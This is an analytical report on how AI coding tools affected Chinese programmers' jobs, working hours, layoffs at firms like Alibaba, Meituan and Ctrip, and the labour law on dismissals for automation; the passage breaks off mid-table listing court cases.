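By October the second stage seemed to be under way. Hyrule Coder told Time Weekly that the pool of outsourced programmers was shrinking sharply, along with jobs for people with only one specialty. Around the same time, rumors spread of mass contractor cuts at one large internet company. Qiu told Jiemian that the cuts had happened and that AI was the basic reason, but he wouldn't confirm any figure.

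No company has published a figure confirming these cuts. Some firms may still have been moving permanent jobs to contractors while others cut their contractors, so the total number of contractors could have changed less than either man's account suggests. But both men deal with many companies or teams, and both describe cuts.

### Who employers still want

Companies still ask Qiu for software architects, who decide how the parts of a large system fit together, and for specialists at Alibaba's grade P8 or above. He said companies now insist on experience in exactly the right line of business, which leaves him far fewer candidates. Algorithm engineers, who design the methods that decide, for example, which products a shopper sees, are the hardest programmers to replace because they have to understand the business. Even among them, employers compete for the best and show little interest in the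 others.

Feng Xu, general manager of a software company in Shanghai, said that two or three years ago he wanted people who typed code quickly, knew the syntax well and could build features fast. Now he looks for people who can break down a vague request, design a system and find the faults in AI-written code. His written test covers Java, Python and the use of AI tools.

The fastest-growing job is forward deployed engineer. These engineers work at a customer's premises and build AI into its operations. At a factory that wants fewer breakdowns, for example, they have to learn how the machines and production line work, decide where AI would help, connect it to the factory's data and get it running. Time Weekly found large Chinese internet companies offering experts in this work 30,000 to 80,000 yuan a month (about $4,300 to $11,500). It also cites a LinkedIn report that advertisements for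 the job grew 42-fold worldwide between 2023 and 2025, but doesn't give the starting number, which was probably small because the job hardly existed in 2023. The low end of the pay range is only 5,000 yuan a month more than Lin Yue was earning at Ctrip a year out of university.

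## Did AI shorten the working day for those who stayed?

Most programmers who described their hours to reporters in 2026 said AI had not shortened their working day. It sped up their coding, but managers then shortened deadlines or assigned more work, and some people stayed later than before. At the big internet companies, overwork continued alongside the layoffs, and one reason people worked so long was fear of being laid off next, although IANS opened its August report by saying that 996 had shifted to "an even harsher reality" in which AI replaces programmers.

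### Later evenings at Ctrip

Ctrip was once known as a "retirement home" among internet companies. According to 36Kr, its programmers started at 10:30 am, took two hours for lunch and could leave at 7 pm. The company released a new version of its main app every two weeks. Soon after Lin Yue joined in 2025, the releases became weekly, and he was working until 10:30 every night.

The old timetable came to six and a half hours of work a day. If Lin still started at 10:30 and took the same lunch, he now worked ten hours a day, or 50 hours over five days instead of 32.5. That would be about 43 hours of overtime a month, above the legal cap of 36, though an hour's break for dinner each day would bring him under it. His week was still shorter than a 996 week, but the change felt drastic because the company had been so easygoing.

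When AI first began writing his code, Lin briefly felt liberated, but then requests started piling up. Product managers who used to wait for a place in the engineers' schedule now asked them to build features first and see how they did, whether or not they were important or even feasible. Lin says the total number of changes grew, so weekly releases didn't just split the same work into smaller versions.

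Lin didn't think the business was growing fast enough to explain the new pace. He said a department that didn't find itself work would become marginal, and marginal departments got cut. He worked in Ctrip's hotel business, the most profitable part of the company, so good results don't seem to have made people there feel safe. He was a junior engineer who had spent a year in one department, and hours elsewhere in the company may have been different.

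### Ten days' work in three

Summing up its interviews, 晚点LatePost wrote that bosses now expect in one day what might once have taken ten. Its clearest individual case is Zhou Ming, the algorithm engineer at Dewu, who lets AI write 80 to 90 per cent of his code. His boss now thinks a ten-day job should take three. Zhou said the work only increases because the company wants efficiency, not an easier life for its staff.

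Whether three days is reasonable depends on how much of the job is coding. Suppose Zhou used to spend 65 per cent of his time on it, as the back-end engineer Wang Guangyan did, and AI makes that part ten times faster. Ten eight-hour days of work then shrink to about 33 hours, which is a little over four normal days, or three days of 11 hours each. Even if the coding took no time, the other work would fill more than nine hours a day. A boss who sees how quickly the code appears can easily set a deadline that leaves too little time for the rest of the job.

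In a section heading, LatePost's reporters describe AI as doubling efficiency and tripling the work. These figures are not measurements. Taken literally, three times the work at twice the speed would turn a 40-hour week into a 60-hour one, the same as 996 with two hours of breaks a day.

Han Zhi, the newly appointed full-stack engineer, told 36Kr that all her deadlines were now counted back from a fixed release date. At 9 pm she still hadn't finished the day's tasks, and she said she was exhausted. Some of her long hours may come from still learning full-stack work and could shrink with practice.

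A larger time saving didn't help Liu Hao, a senior back-end engineer at another big internet company. During the Lunar New Year holiday, he found that a single sentence could get AI to do seven days' development in two hours. When *Chinese Programmers' "AI Split Personality"* (Sun, 2026) told his story in May, Liu had not had a weekend off in three months. His company had given the project he was leading to another team and moved him to an internal efficiency system that had little hope of success.

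### Checking, studying and covering for colleagues

AI also changes what programmers like Zhou do during the day. They used to work on one request at a time and now supervise agents working on several. The agents can produce far more code than before, but the programmers can't make proportionally more decisions about whether it is safe to use.

Zhou also loses time to the unchecked AI-written work that colleagues send him. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its code changes were similarly overloaded. A firm that measures only how fast each person hands work on will count the hours Zhou's colleagues save but not the hours he spends fixing their work.

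Studying takes up more of the evening. Jiang Tong, who joined ByteDance as a graduate in 2023, leaves work at 9 pm, two hours after the end of the 10 am to 7 pm working day the company set in 2021. He then spends an hour or two reading AI-written code. Nobody ordered him to, but his team had begun to track AI use, and he worried that he lacked the experience to judge the code. From about March, his managers also sent round new articles and guides to AI tools every day, and he had to keep up with them while finishing his normal requests.

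Those who stay also take on the work of people who have left. If a team loses a quarter of its staff and keeps all its projects, everyone who remains has a third more to do. Zhang Rui, the manager who had to make a cut of almost that size, told LatePost that covering all the work with the remaining staff was harder than the dismissals. An increase of about a third in output per person would have made up for the missing staff, but his company made the cuts before it had any organised way to achieve it.

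Smaller teams can avoid longer days by cutting some of their work. An infrastructure engineer at Meta, which announced 8,000 layoffs in May, told 36Kr that he and his colleagues had been using AI to do all the things they previously had no time for. After the layoffs, those who stayed started dropping the less necessary tasks. Chinese managers could do the same, as Zhang did with some of his projects, but it is harder for a team that thinks it needs those projects to survive.

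### Busy because of the layoffs

When LatePost's reporter visited Alibaba's Xixi campus in Hangzhou one weekend afternoon, many people were at their desks. He Chuan, the engineer building a coding agent there, said "AI anxiety" was keeping them busy. Anyone with an AI project to show hoped it would count in their favour if layoffs came.

This produced a lot of duplicated work. He described engineers at Alibaba's grade P7 automating a single step, P8s trying to cover a whole area of the business, and P9s planning an even larger platform. By the time he had an idea for a small tool, somebody more senior might already have included it in a bigger one. He compared it to a battle royale, a game in which players fight until one is left. He thought general coding tools could already do most of what his team was building, but his boss kept asking for something that would look distinctive in reports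 to senior management.

Cang Shu, the former Meituan engineer, said departments with no growth were the keenest on AI because they needed a new story to tell. He had worked on both food delivery and drones there, and the pressure to use AI was much stronger in food delivery. If he is right, some of the busiest teams may be the ones most worried about closure, so long hours don't mean that a business has plenty of useful work.

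Some people still felt the pressure at home. Li Hao, the back-end engineer at Meituan, told LatePost that for a time he would sit on the edge of his bed until dawn, afraid to sleep because he would then have to face another day of it. He forgot things as soon as people told him, and he worried that his team was falling behind others.

### The limits on overtime

DJI, however, moved toward shorter hours in 2025, when it began sending its staff home by 9 pm. The government was also campaigning against "involution" (*neijuan*), competition in which everyone tries harder and nobody gets ahead. In January 2026 Kang Yi, the head of the National Bureau of Statistics, said the campaign was producing results, as 王 (2026) reported in the bureau's newspaper, China Information News. Kang was talking about competition across the economy and gave no figure for the campaign's effect on working hours.

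A closing time limits how long people stay in the office but doesn't reduce their workload. Jiang's 9 pm departure would have complied with DJI's rule, which would not have covered his studying afterwards. Unless managers also allow more time for each request, programmers may just finish the work at home. Jiang regularly stayed two hours late at ByteDance, which suggests that official hours can slip too, at least in some teams.

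In *Stronger legal protections, smarter time management and a cultural shift*, an April article in the state-run weekly Beijing Review, 张 (2026) argued that workers' rest needs institutional protection and cannot depend on self-discipline or employers' goodwill.

### Why the national average doesn't settle it

China's official average working week has fallen slightly since 2024, after a long rise. 田 (2024), in *中国人工时创20年新高 超“六天八小时”工作制*, put the 2023 average at 49 hours, the highest in almost two decades. It had risen by one and a half hours between 2015 and 2020, and by another two between 2020 and 2023. Those last two hours add up to 13 extra eight-hour days a year.

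| Period | Average hours a week at Chinese enterprises |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about 45.5 |
| 2020 | about 47 |
| 2023 | 49 |
| 2024 | 49 |
| 2025 | 48.6 |
| October 2025 | 48.4 |
| January to May 2026 | 48 to 48.3 |
| October 2026 | 48.3 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *中国“社畜”加班略有缓解 内卷程度仍领跑全球* (2026). The 2025 figure may be the average for December alone, because 王 lists the same 48.6 hours among the statistics for that month. The two October figures make a cleaner comparison. The bureau gave 48.4 hours for October 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Overall stable employment situation, urban survey unemployment rate decreased* (2025), and 48.3 hours for October 2026 in 国家统计局's *10月份国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优* (2026). The average week therefore got six minutes shorter during the year when coding agents spread through Chinese companies.

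Neither labour economist cited by Deutsche Welle gave AI as a reason for the decline. Mao Yufei pointed mainly to slower economic growth, along with better labour protection and more flexible work through online platforms. Zeng Xiangquan thought that hours were near their upper limit and that the campaign against involution had helped.

In October 2026 the output index for information transmission, software and IT services was 9.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, twice the growth rate for services as a whole, so slow growth elsewhere is a poor guide to what happened in software. Programmers could have been working longer hours while shorter hours in slower-growing industries pulled the average down.

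There are also too few programmers to move the average much. If one in fifty of the people counted were programmers, and each began working ten more hours a week, the national average would rise by only 12 minutes. The average also combines very different jobs. Zeng said that drivers and delivery riders often work past the limits of endurance, while staff at electricity and gas monopolies rarely work very long hours. Ouyang likewise found that there was less overwork in the state sector, and that the renewed rise in overwork after 2015 was at least as large among manual workers as among professionals.

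Many of those workers work long hours because they need the money. The economist Zhang Dandan warned in The East is Read's *Why mandating fewer working hours in China may be premature* that shorter hours without protected incomes would leave them worse off. Some casual factory workers work 10 to 12 hours a day, six or seven days a week. A salaried programmer who stays until 10:30 pm without overtime pay is mostly trying to keep his job, so a policy or a downturn that changes factory hours may not change his.

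A survey that followed the same programmers from before their firms adopted coding agents would be much better evidence than the national average for working hours or a few interviews. People who feel overworked may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so interviews may overrepresent them. The national average can fall even if everyone who stayed is working as late as before, because a programmer who worked 60 hours a week drops out of it when he loses his job.

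## Was AI the cause of the layoffs?

AI directly caused some of the layoffs, mainly among front-end engineers, and probably influenced many more. It was rarely the only cause. Meituan had just fought a price war that turned a large profit into a large loss, and at least one profitable company dismissed people before its AI tools were ready to do their work. 36Kr attributed the layoffs to a combination of efficiency gains, stagnant older businesses and the cost of investing in AI. Many who lost their jobs couldn't say which cause had mattered most.

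### Four explanations

The most direct explanation is that AI now does work that companies used to pay programmers for. Zhao Shu, the Shanghai front-end engineer, lost her job this way. Zhu Jiang, who has worked in the industry for 11 years and is now at a foreign company, told 晚点LatePost that tokens will get cheaper and models better, while people who stay at a company for years expect raises. By that reasoning, even if an engineer and an AI agent were equally good value today, the agent would be better value next year. Zhu thinks the industry may need only a fifth of its engineers.

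Firms may also be cutting staff because of gains they expect from AI but haven't achieved. He Chuan, the Alibaba engineer building a coding agent, is certain that AI will replace most programmers. But he told LatePost that the models aren't good enough yet, and that programmers have at most one or two safe years left. An employer who agrees has reasons to cut staff early, since severance rises with each year of service and nobody wants to look slower than a rival. But the gains may not arrive. The chief technology officer of an AI company told 36Kr that firms can't treat AI as a wishing well. AI needs good data, which many companies have never put in order, and many delays come from people rather than slow coding.

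AI can also lead to layoffs without replacing workers, because companies need money to pay for chips and data centres. Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In a memo on the first round, quoted by Nanfengchuang, a senior vice-president acknowledged that the company was performing well and said it was moving resources to its "biggest bets". 36Kr lists the same pressure on cash from AI spending among the causes of the Chinese layoffs.

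Finally, AI may be a convenient explanation for cuts companies would have made anyway. Chen Cheng's team built AI agents for business customers, in a Chinese market that grew by 78 per cent in 2025. At the tenders he attended, the largest companies kept lowering their prices and would rather lose money than lose the contract. He told Nanfengchuang that weak results were the direct reason his company closed the business. He also estimated that one or two people with AI could replace his team, and anyone who had heard only that would probably have blamed AI for the closure.

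Public statements don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Chinese courts have ruled against employers who dismissed people to replace them with AI, so firms have a reason to describe AI layoffs as ordinary business adjustments. Managers have the opposite incentive inside the company, because they can present a smaller team that uses more AI as an achievement.

### Why higher productivity need not reduce jobs

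Even if AI makes every programmer more productive, the effect on jobs depends on how much software people want:

jobs = output ÷ output per worker

Suppose a company has 100 programmers who each build one feature a month, and AI doubles their output. If the company wants 150 features a month, it needs only 75 programmers, so 25 lose their jobs. If it wants 200, it still needs all 100, and if it wants 250, it has to hire another 25.

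Demand is likely to rise somewhat, because higher productivity makes software cheaper to produce. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If AI multiplies output per worker by *g* and the price falls in proportion, customers want *gᵉ* times as much software, and the number of jobs is multiplied by *g*^(*e* − 1). If *g* is 2 and *e* is about 0.58, demand rises by half and a quarter of the jobs disappear. An elasticity of 1 leaves employment unchanged, and a higher one increases it. These results apply if wages are the only cost and firms pass all the savings on to customers.

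The software company head who wanted to expand his business fivefold was betting on an elasticity of at least 1. He told 36Kr that his programmers had taken a long time to learn the industry and that each was an asset. 36Kr doubted that the market had room for so much more software.

That doubt is strongest for the big consumer apps. Meituan and Ctrip earn money from meals and hotel rooms, so a new feature is worth building only if it brings in more orders or saves money. Lin Yue found that few of the changes he coded at Ctrip outperformed what they replaced, which suggests Ctrip didn't need many more of them. A factory that could never afford its own software may buy a lot of it once the price falls, but it won't necessarily hire the people Ctrip dismissed.

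The 9.2 per cent annual rise in the output index for software and related services gives a rough idea of how fast demand is growing. At that rate, employment stays level only if output per worker also rises by 9.2 per cent. If output per worker rose by 30 per cent, which is how much software releases increased among the heaviest adopters in the study by Demirer and colleagues, 16 per cent of the jobs would disappear. This is only an illustration, because the index also covers telecoms and doesn't count software releases. Still, AI could reduce the number of jobs without making programmers 100 times, or even twice, as productive.

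### Cuts that came before the tools worked

If AI replaced people, it should have been doing their work before they left. Zhao Shu's case fits this well, because she had stopped receiving requests before her company dismissed her.

At Zhang Rui's company, the layoffs came first. The company ordered cuts that he thought premature, and he told LatePost that the shortage of people then forced those who stayed to use AI. The layoffs had therefore caused much of the AI use, but someone who visited his department that summer and saw a smaller team using far more AI could easily have concluded that AI had replaced the missing people.

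Meituan's case is less clear. When management began pushing AI in March, Li Hao concluded that layoffs were certain within six months or a year. They began about two months later, in early May, before the company started merging front-end and back-end development. Programmers can change how they write code in two months, but that is probably too little time for a company to learn how many programmers it can do without. The software firm that doubled its output took ten months and made most of its AI gains gradually. Meituan's managers therefore probably based at least some of the cuts on gains they expected.

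The tools kept improving, so cuts that were premature in February may have looked reasonable by autumn. In an August survey by the professional networking site Maimai, 27 per cent of respondents said they had run an AI agent for at least an hour without a break. Of those who had run a coding agent for that long, 63 per cent said AI did more than half of their work, according to National Business Daily's *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (2026). These are respondents' own estimates, and the second figure covers only the heaviest users.

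### Could layoffs pay for Alibaba's AI?

In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba's operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan in cash, but the company spent 67.7 billion (about $10 billion) on capital projects, mostly AI infrastructure. Free cash flow, roughly what remains after capital spending, was an outflow of 44.7 billion yuan. 饶 (2026) reports the September quarter figures in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

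| Billion yuan | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 38.7 | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −18.8 | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Operating income | 35.0 | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Loss of the AI models and apps division | 3.2 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

Layoffs could pay for very little of Alibaba's capital spending, which is a reason to doubt that the company dismissed programmers to fund it. If each of Alibaba's 132,165 employees earned 25,000 yuan a month, as Lin Yue did at Ctrip, the entire payroll would be 9.9 billion yuan a quarter, or about 15 per cent of the June quarter's capital spending. Dismissing 1,000 engineers who each cost 50,000 yuan a month would save 150 million yuan a quarter, or 0.2 per cent of that spending.

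Alibaba wasn't running out of money either. At the end of June it had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and investments it could easily sell, enough to cover the same outflow for more than ten quarters. In August it sold new shares for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars and said all the proceeds would go into AI.

Layoffs make more difference to profit than to cash, because a salary reduces profit straight away, while the cost of a data centre reduces it gradually as the equipment loses value. A saving of 150 million yuan would equal about 1 per cent of Alibaba's operating income in the June quarter.

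Spending on AI may also reduce the money available for wages in a team's budget. Alibaba's product and development staff reportedly each get a token allowance of about 8,000 yuan a month, so tokens for three people cost almost as much as Lin's salary. A manager who has to pay for both from a fixed budget might give up one engineer so that the others can use AI. Xiaomi's reported order to cut labour costs, as opposed to headcount, is consistent with this pressure, but also with an ordinary savings drive.

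Alibaba's product development costs point to a change in the kind of staff it wants. They rose by half, from 15.0 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 22.5 billion a year later. Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to technology infrastructure, but also to research and development staff. So it was spending more on these staff in the same quarter that engineers were leaving Fliggy, its travel service. The company didn't disclose how much of the extra 7.5 billion went to infrastructure and how much to staff, or whether it had hired more researchers or paid existing ones more. Share awards to product development staff were about 1.5 billion yuan in both quarters.

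Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half. If AI spending is driving the layoffs, they should continue until then, even if Alibaba's shopping business does well. Wu also said the company might reduce its long-term plans for computing power because government policies on it were changing. If spending is the cause, that reduction should ease the pressure on jobs.

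### Meituan and the delivery price war

Alibaba was also losing money on food delivery, where it subsidised orders to compete with Meituan and JD.com. The three companies' subsidies and related selling costs exceeded 100 billion yuan in two quarters of 2025, according to TechNode's *China's food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14B* (2025). National Business Daily's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期* (2026) puts the cost of the whole price war at over 200 billion yuan.

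Meituan suffered most because delivery is central to its business. Its *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports a profit of 35.8 billion yuan in 2024 and a loss of 23.4 billion in 2025. Its core local business, which includes food delivery and restaurant vouchers, went from an operating profit of 52.4 billion yuan to a loss of 6.9 billion, which Meituan attributed to competition. 36Kr argues that the price war pushed Meituan into layoffs before other companies because it already made little profit per employee.

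Losses may still explain Meituan's layoffs, although most of the reported cuts took place in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made a profit of 2.2 billion yuan. A company has to plan layoffs in advance, and in early spring Meituan's managers were still looking at losses, including another 6.8 billion yuan in the first quarter. The recovery was also weaker than it seemed. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months* (2026) reports an operating profit of 2.7 billion yuan for the second quarter, but this included 3.5 billion of "other gains", partly from investments. Without them, Meituan would have made an operating loss of 0.8 billion.

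The layoffs could offset only a little of Meituan's 2025 loss. Meituan said fewer than 2,000 employees had left. If each had cost the company 600,000 yuan a year, their departure would save at most 1.2 billion yuan, about 5 per cent of that loss. Meituan made 2.07 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of 18.6 billion a year earlier, according to 金融界's *美团三季度扭亏为盈，研发开支同比增11.3%主要因AI投入增加* (2026). Most of this improvement came from the price war easing. The company also had 168 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments in June, slightly more than at the end of 2025. It could have afforded to keep these employees, but after such a loss managers may have wanted to save wherever they could.

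Meituan was meanwhile spending more of its research budget on AI. Its research and development spending rose by 22.5 per cent in the second quarter, to 7.7 billion yuan, and the company named AI investment as the main reason. It had attributed a similar rise at the end of 2025 to both AI investment and higher staff costs. That it no longer mentioned staff costs would fit a shift of money from salaries to AI, though a single line of commentary in a company's accounts is weak evidence.

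One Meituan employee told 36Kr that AI is less useful to Meituan than to companies that operate entirely online, because so much of Meituan's work takes place in restaurants and on the road. He took the cuts as a warning that if even Meituan could use AI to reduce its staff, other firms would surely follow. But if AI is less useful to Meituan, there is reason to doubt that it explains why the company cut jobs early. The price war better explains the timing, though AI may have influenced which engineers Meituan thought it could spare.

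Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, expects the company to spend less on AI equipment in 2027 than in 2026, and the delivery subsidies are shrinking. If Meituan keeps cutting engineers while its profits recover and its AI spending falls, the case that AI is doing their work will be much stronger.

Financial trouble can't explain every layoff. Zhang Rui's company and Lin Yue's department at Ctrip were both profitable. 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026) reports that Dai Kebin, the chief executive of the recruitment site Liepin, said most technology companies making layoffs in 2026 had rising profits. But he was describing companies worldwide, and his main example was Amazon. Alibaba's profit was falling in the June quarter, and 36Kr reports that Baidu's advertising business, long its main source of revenue, had been shrinking.

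### Job advertisements for programmers and AI specialists

If weak business alone caused the layoffs, employers should be advertising fewer jobs of every kind, whereas companies reorganising around AI should be advertising more AI jobs and fewer others.

Maimai's data on graduate recruitment show the second pattern. Advertisements for new graduates rose by 3.6 per cent in the first five months of 2026, and those for AI jobs rose by 47.3 per cent, according to 凤凰网科技's *脉脉发布校招数据* (2026). The share for AI jobs rose from 26.4 per cent in 2025 to 37.6 per cent in 2026. These figures imply that advertisements for jobs outside AI fell by about 12 per cent, from about 74 of every 100 advertisements in 2025 to about 65 for every 104 a year later.

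Some of this change may be relabelling. An employer who wanted a front-end engineer in 2025 could advertise for an "AI full-stack engineer" in 2026 for much the same work. For every 100 advertisements in 2025, advertisements for AI jobs rose by about 12 and those for other jobs fell by about 9, so relabelling could in principle account for the whole decline in other jobs. Back-end and front-end development also remained among the ten most advertised graduate jobs. The data cover jobs of all kinds, so they don't show how many ordinary programming jobs disappeared.

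Estimates of how fast AI recruitment is growing differ enormously:

| Source of the data | Period | What it counts | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Reuters | 2025 | AI-related job advertisements | 74% |
| Maimai | January to May 2026 | Graduate AI jobs | 47% |
| Maimai | January to July 2026 | New AI jobs in technology and related industries | 789% |
| Zhaopin | January to June 2026 | All jobs in the AI industry | 11% |

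Much of the difference comes from what each site counts. 凤凰网科技's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026) shows that Zhaopin's figure includes accountants and salespeople at AI companies. The figure leaves out AI engineers at banks or carmakers. An increase as large as 789 per cent probably reflects a change in what employers call an AI job as well as new demand, so it shouldn't be read as a ninefold increase in hiring.

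The recruitment sites agree more closely about the kind of AI worker employers want, which is mainly someone who can build applications. Application development accounted for 61 per cent of AI job advertisements on Maimai, compared with 25 per cent for work on the underlying technology. Zhaopin found that demand for developers of AI agents had more than tripled. Liepin's report with Tsinghua University found that the share of AI demand for work on basic algorithms and models fell from about 50 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent. Building an agent for a company is still software engineering, so some of the programmers who lost their jobs could move into this work.

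Programmers who learn to build agents may be better paid. Caixin reported in October that software and algorithm jobs in newer technologies paid an average of 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times as much as traditional programming jobs. But a programmer who learns these skills won't necessarily get a 60 per cent raise, because the better-paid jobs may go to people with more experience or better degrees.

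Chen Cheng's job search suggests that advertised openings can make AI work look easier to find than it is. He had led an AI agent team, so employers should have been competing to hire him. In almost two months he sent 60 or 70 applications and got 10 interviews, four of which reached the final round. A year earlier, he had received 10 offers from 20 or 30 applications. Zhaopin reported 2.62 openings for every AI engineer looking for work, but that is a national average across many industries. Employers may also leave a job open until they find someone with exactly the right background.

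Maimai's founder, Lin Fan, expects technology companies to hire almost nobody except AI talent in 2027. He counts anyone who can use AI well as AI talent, including salespeople and designers. His company sells recruitment services, so it benefits when employers worry about finding such people.

### Citi's estimate and the meaning of exposure

Citibank estimated that AI puts 9.6 per cent of all Chinese jobs at high risk of displacement, and 13.6 per cent of those held by people in their twenties, according to the Reuters report in The Manila Times. IANS attributed what is almost certainly the first figure to unnamed experts.

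Researchers usually estimate a job's exposure to AI by dividing it into tasks and judging which of them AI could do. A worker is exposed if AI could do much of the job, and displaced only if an employer then cuts the job. Before that happens, the employer has to adopt AI, get it to work at an acceptable cost, and decide to employ fewer people instead of producing more.

Suppose 100 people have jobs highly exposed to AI, and half of them work for companies that adopt it. If AI saves those companies 30 per cent of the labour in these jobs, it does the work of 15 people. If extra demand then absorbs half of the time saved, seven or eight jobs are lost. This invented example shows how 100 exposed jobs can lead to far fewer layoffs.

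Exposure to AI doesn't determine who loses a job. AI can write both front-end and back-end code, so an exposure score based only on tasks would rate both kinds of engineers as highly exposed. But front-end engineers seem to have lost more of their work.

Reuters found a clearer case of displacement outside programming. Ayase, a 22-year-old producer of short online dramas, worked in a production department of 30 to 40 people. When the studio switched to AI-generated actors and sets, it cut each group to about 10 people and kept only two for filming with real actors. She lost her job in February. Even a human actor with only a few lines could cost thousands of yuan a day, so the studio had an obvious reason to replace filming altogether.

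Citi's higher figure for people in their twenties fits the Stanford University finding that employment among young American software developers has fallen since late 2022. But the decline began well before coding agents, and AI may not explain all of it. Large companies in Canada had already frozen technical hiring when a Chinese graduate interviewed by Nanfengchuang finished a computing degree there in the winter of 2024 with almost perfect marks. The magazine attributes the layoffs of that period to overexpansion during the pandemic. In China, a record 12.7 million university graduates were competing for fewer jobs and lower starting pay in 2026, which would have made it harder for young programmers to find work even without AI.

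### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different pattern of cuts.

| If the main cause is... | Cuts should fall on... | Afterwards... |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing the work | teams where AI already does the job, including profitable ones | the smaller team keeps up its output without longer hours |
| gains that managers expect | teams where AI doesn't yet work well | projects slip, hours rise or the firm rehires |
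| the cost of AI | expensive staff outside AI, whether or not they use it | cuts ease when AI spending falls |
| weak business | loss-making or stagnant units, across all kinds of jobs | hiring recovers with sales |

To test these patterns, researchers would need monthly records from inside several companies. The records would need to show each team's employees and contractors by job, its pay and token costs, its sales, the work it completed, and the date it began using AI tools routinely. Researchers could then compare teams that had similar results but began using AI at different times. If a team that used agents lost 30 of its 100 people and a similar team without agents lost 10, AI might account for the other 20.

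Such a comparison could still make AI look responsible for cuts that would have happened anyway. If Cang Shu is right that departments with no growth were the keenest on AI, many of the teams that adopted it early were already likely to shrink. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying a company that gave all its teams the same tools on the same day, then comparing jobs that AI does well with jobs it does badly in the same business.

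Contractor records matter as much as staff records, because researchers who check only staff records could mistake a company's switch from staff to contractors for replacement by AI.

Companies could answer part of the question without disclosing their personnel files. Alibaba, for example, could report how much of the 7.5 billion yuan increase in its product development costs went to computing and how much to salaries. It could also publish the number of engineers it employs outside its AI division.

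## Can a Chinese firm lawfully dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

A Chinese firm usually can't lawfully dismiss a worker who hasn't agreed to leave if the reason it gives is that AI can do the job. Arbitration panels and courts in at least four Chinese cities have ruled against employers who dismissed someone after automating the job. But the usual penalty is twice the ordinary severance, which for a programmer with one year's service is only two months' pay. An employer can also avoid having to justify a dismissal by negotiating an exit or waiting for the contract to expire.

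### The grounds for dismissal

Under the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, employers can dismiss people only on grounds that the law recognises. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) gives the current text in Chinese and English.

Article 39 covers misconduct, such as a serious breach of company rules, and the worker gets no severance. Article 40 covers workers who have done nothing wrong, and the employer must give them 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. It applies if a worker can't do any available job after sick leave, or is still not up to the work after training or a transfer. It also applies if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that the contract can't be carried out, and talks about amending it have failed. The employers in all four AI cases relied on this last ground, Article 40(3).

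A firm might try to dismiss programmers for incompetence if they are slow to take up AI, but it would have to show that they couldn't do the job, provide training or a different post, and then show that they still couldn't do it. Kunlun Tech, which threatened to dismiss the bottom 5 to 20 per cent of its technical staff, would find it hard to show this by ranking alone, because someone ranks last even when everyone can do the job.

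Article 42 protects some people from dismissal under Article 40 and from mass layoffs. They include women who are pregnant, on maternity leave or nursing, and workers with at least 15 years' service who are less than five years from retirement. The protection for long service does little for programmers, who reach the industry's age-35 threshold decades before they can retire.

### Does a mass layoff need government approval?

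Reuters reported in June, in an article carried by The Manila Times, that Chinese companies must seek government approval to cut more than 10 per cent of their workforce. The law differs on both the approval requirement and the 10 per cent threshold.

Article 41 applies when a company wants to lay off at least 20 people, or fewer if they make up at least 10 per cent of its staff. The company must explain the situation to the union or all employees 30 days in advance, listen to their opinions and then report its plan to the labour authorities. In the copy of the *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* kept by the CECC, a US congressional commission, the Chinese verb is *baogao*, "report", and nothing in the article requires the authorities to approve the plan. Officials could still discourage a company from going ahead, so Reuters may have been describing what happens in practice.

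Meituan has about 110,000 employees. By Reuters' account of the threshold, it could lay off 10,000 of them without involving the government, but under Article 41 the procedure starts at 20 layoffs.

The company also needs a reason. It qualifies if it is reorganising under the bankruptcy law, in serious difficulty, or facing a major change in economic conditions. It also qualifies if it has carried out a "major technological updating" and still has too many employees after amending their contracts. AI seems to fit this last case well.

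In Workers' Daily's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that AI falls under Article 41, which covers changes in "objective economic circumstances", rather than Article 40(3), which covers changes in "objective circumstances". Because the law lists technological innovation under Article 41, he says, an employer can't use the same innovation to dismiss one person under Article 40(3).

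If he is right, a firm of 1,000 people has a lawful way to lay off 20 engineers because of AI, but not to dismiss only five against their will. Even so, few companies seem to use Article 41 for this. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told the newspaper that it is unclear what counts as a major innovation, the procedure is demanding and the cost is high.

Article 41 also limits whom a company can lay off. The company must give priority to keeping employees who have open-ended or long fixed-term contracts, and those who are the only earner in a family with elderly or under-age dependants. If it hires again within six months, it must tell the people it laid off and prefer them over equally suitable applicants. The only child with sick parents whom Zhang Rui had to dismiss might have had priority to stay under Article 41. But Zhang's one-to-one talks look more like negotiated exits than a mass layoff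 under that article, although 晚点LatePost doesn't say what legal basis his company used.

### Four workers who won

A Chinese labour dispute normally goes to an arbitration panel first. Either side can then sue in a district court and appeal to an intermediate court. All four of these disputes reached the courts.

| City | Worker | Case published | What the employer had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Liu, map-data collector, hired in 2009 | December 2025 | reportedly 791,815 yuan |
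| Hangzhou | Zhou, quality supervisor at an AI company, hired in 2022 | April 2026 | over 260,000 yuan |
| Guangzhou | Wei, graphic designer, more than three years' service | June 2026 | 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 already paid |
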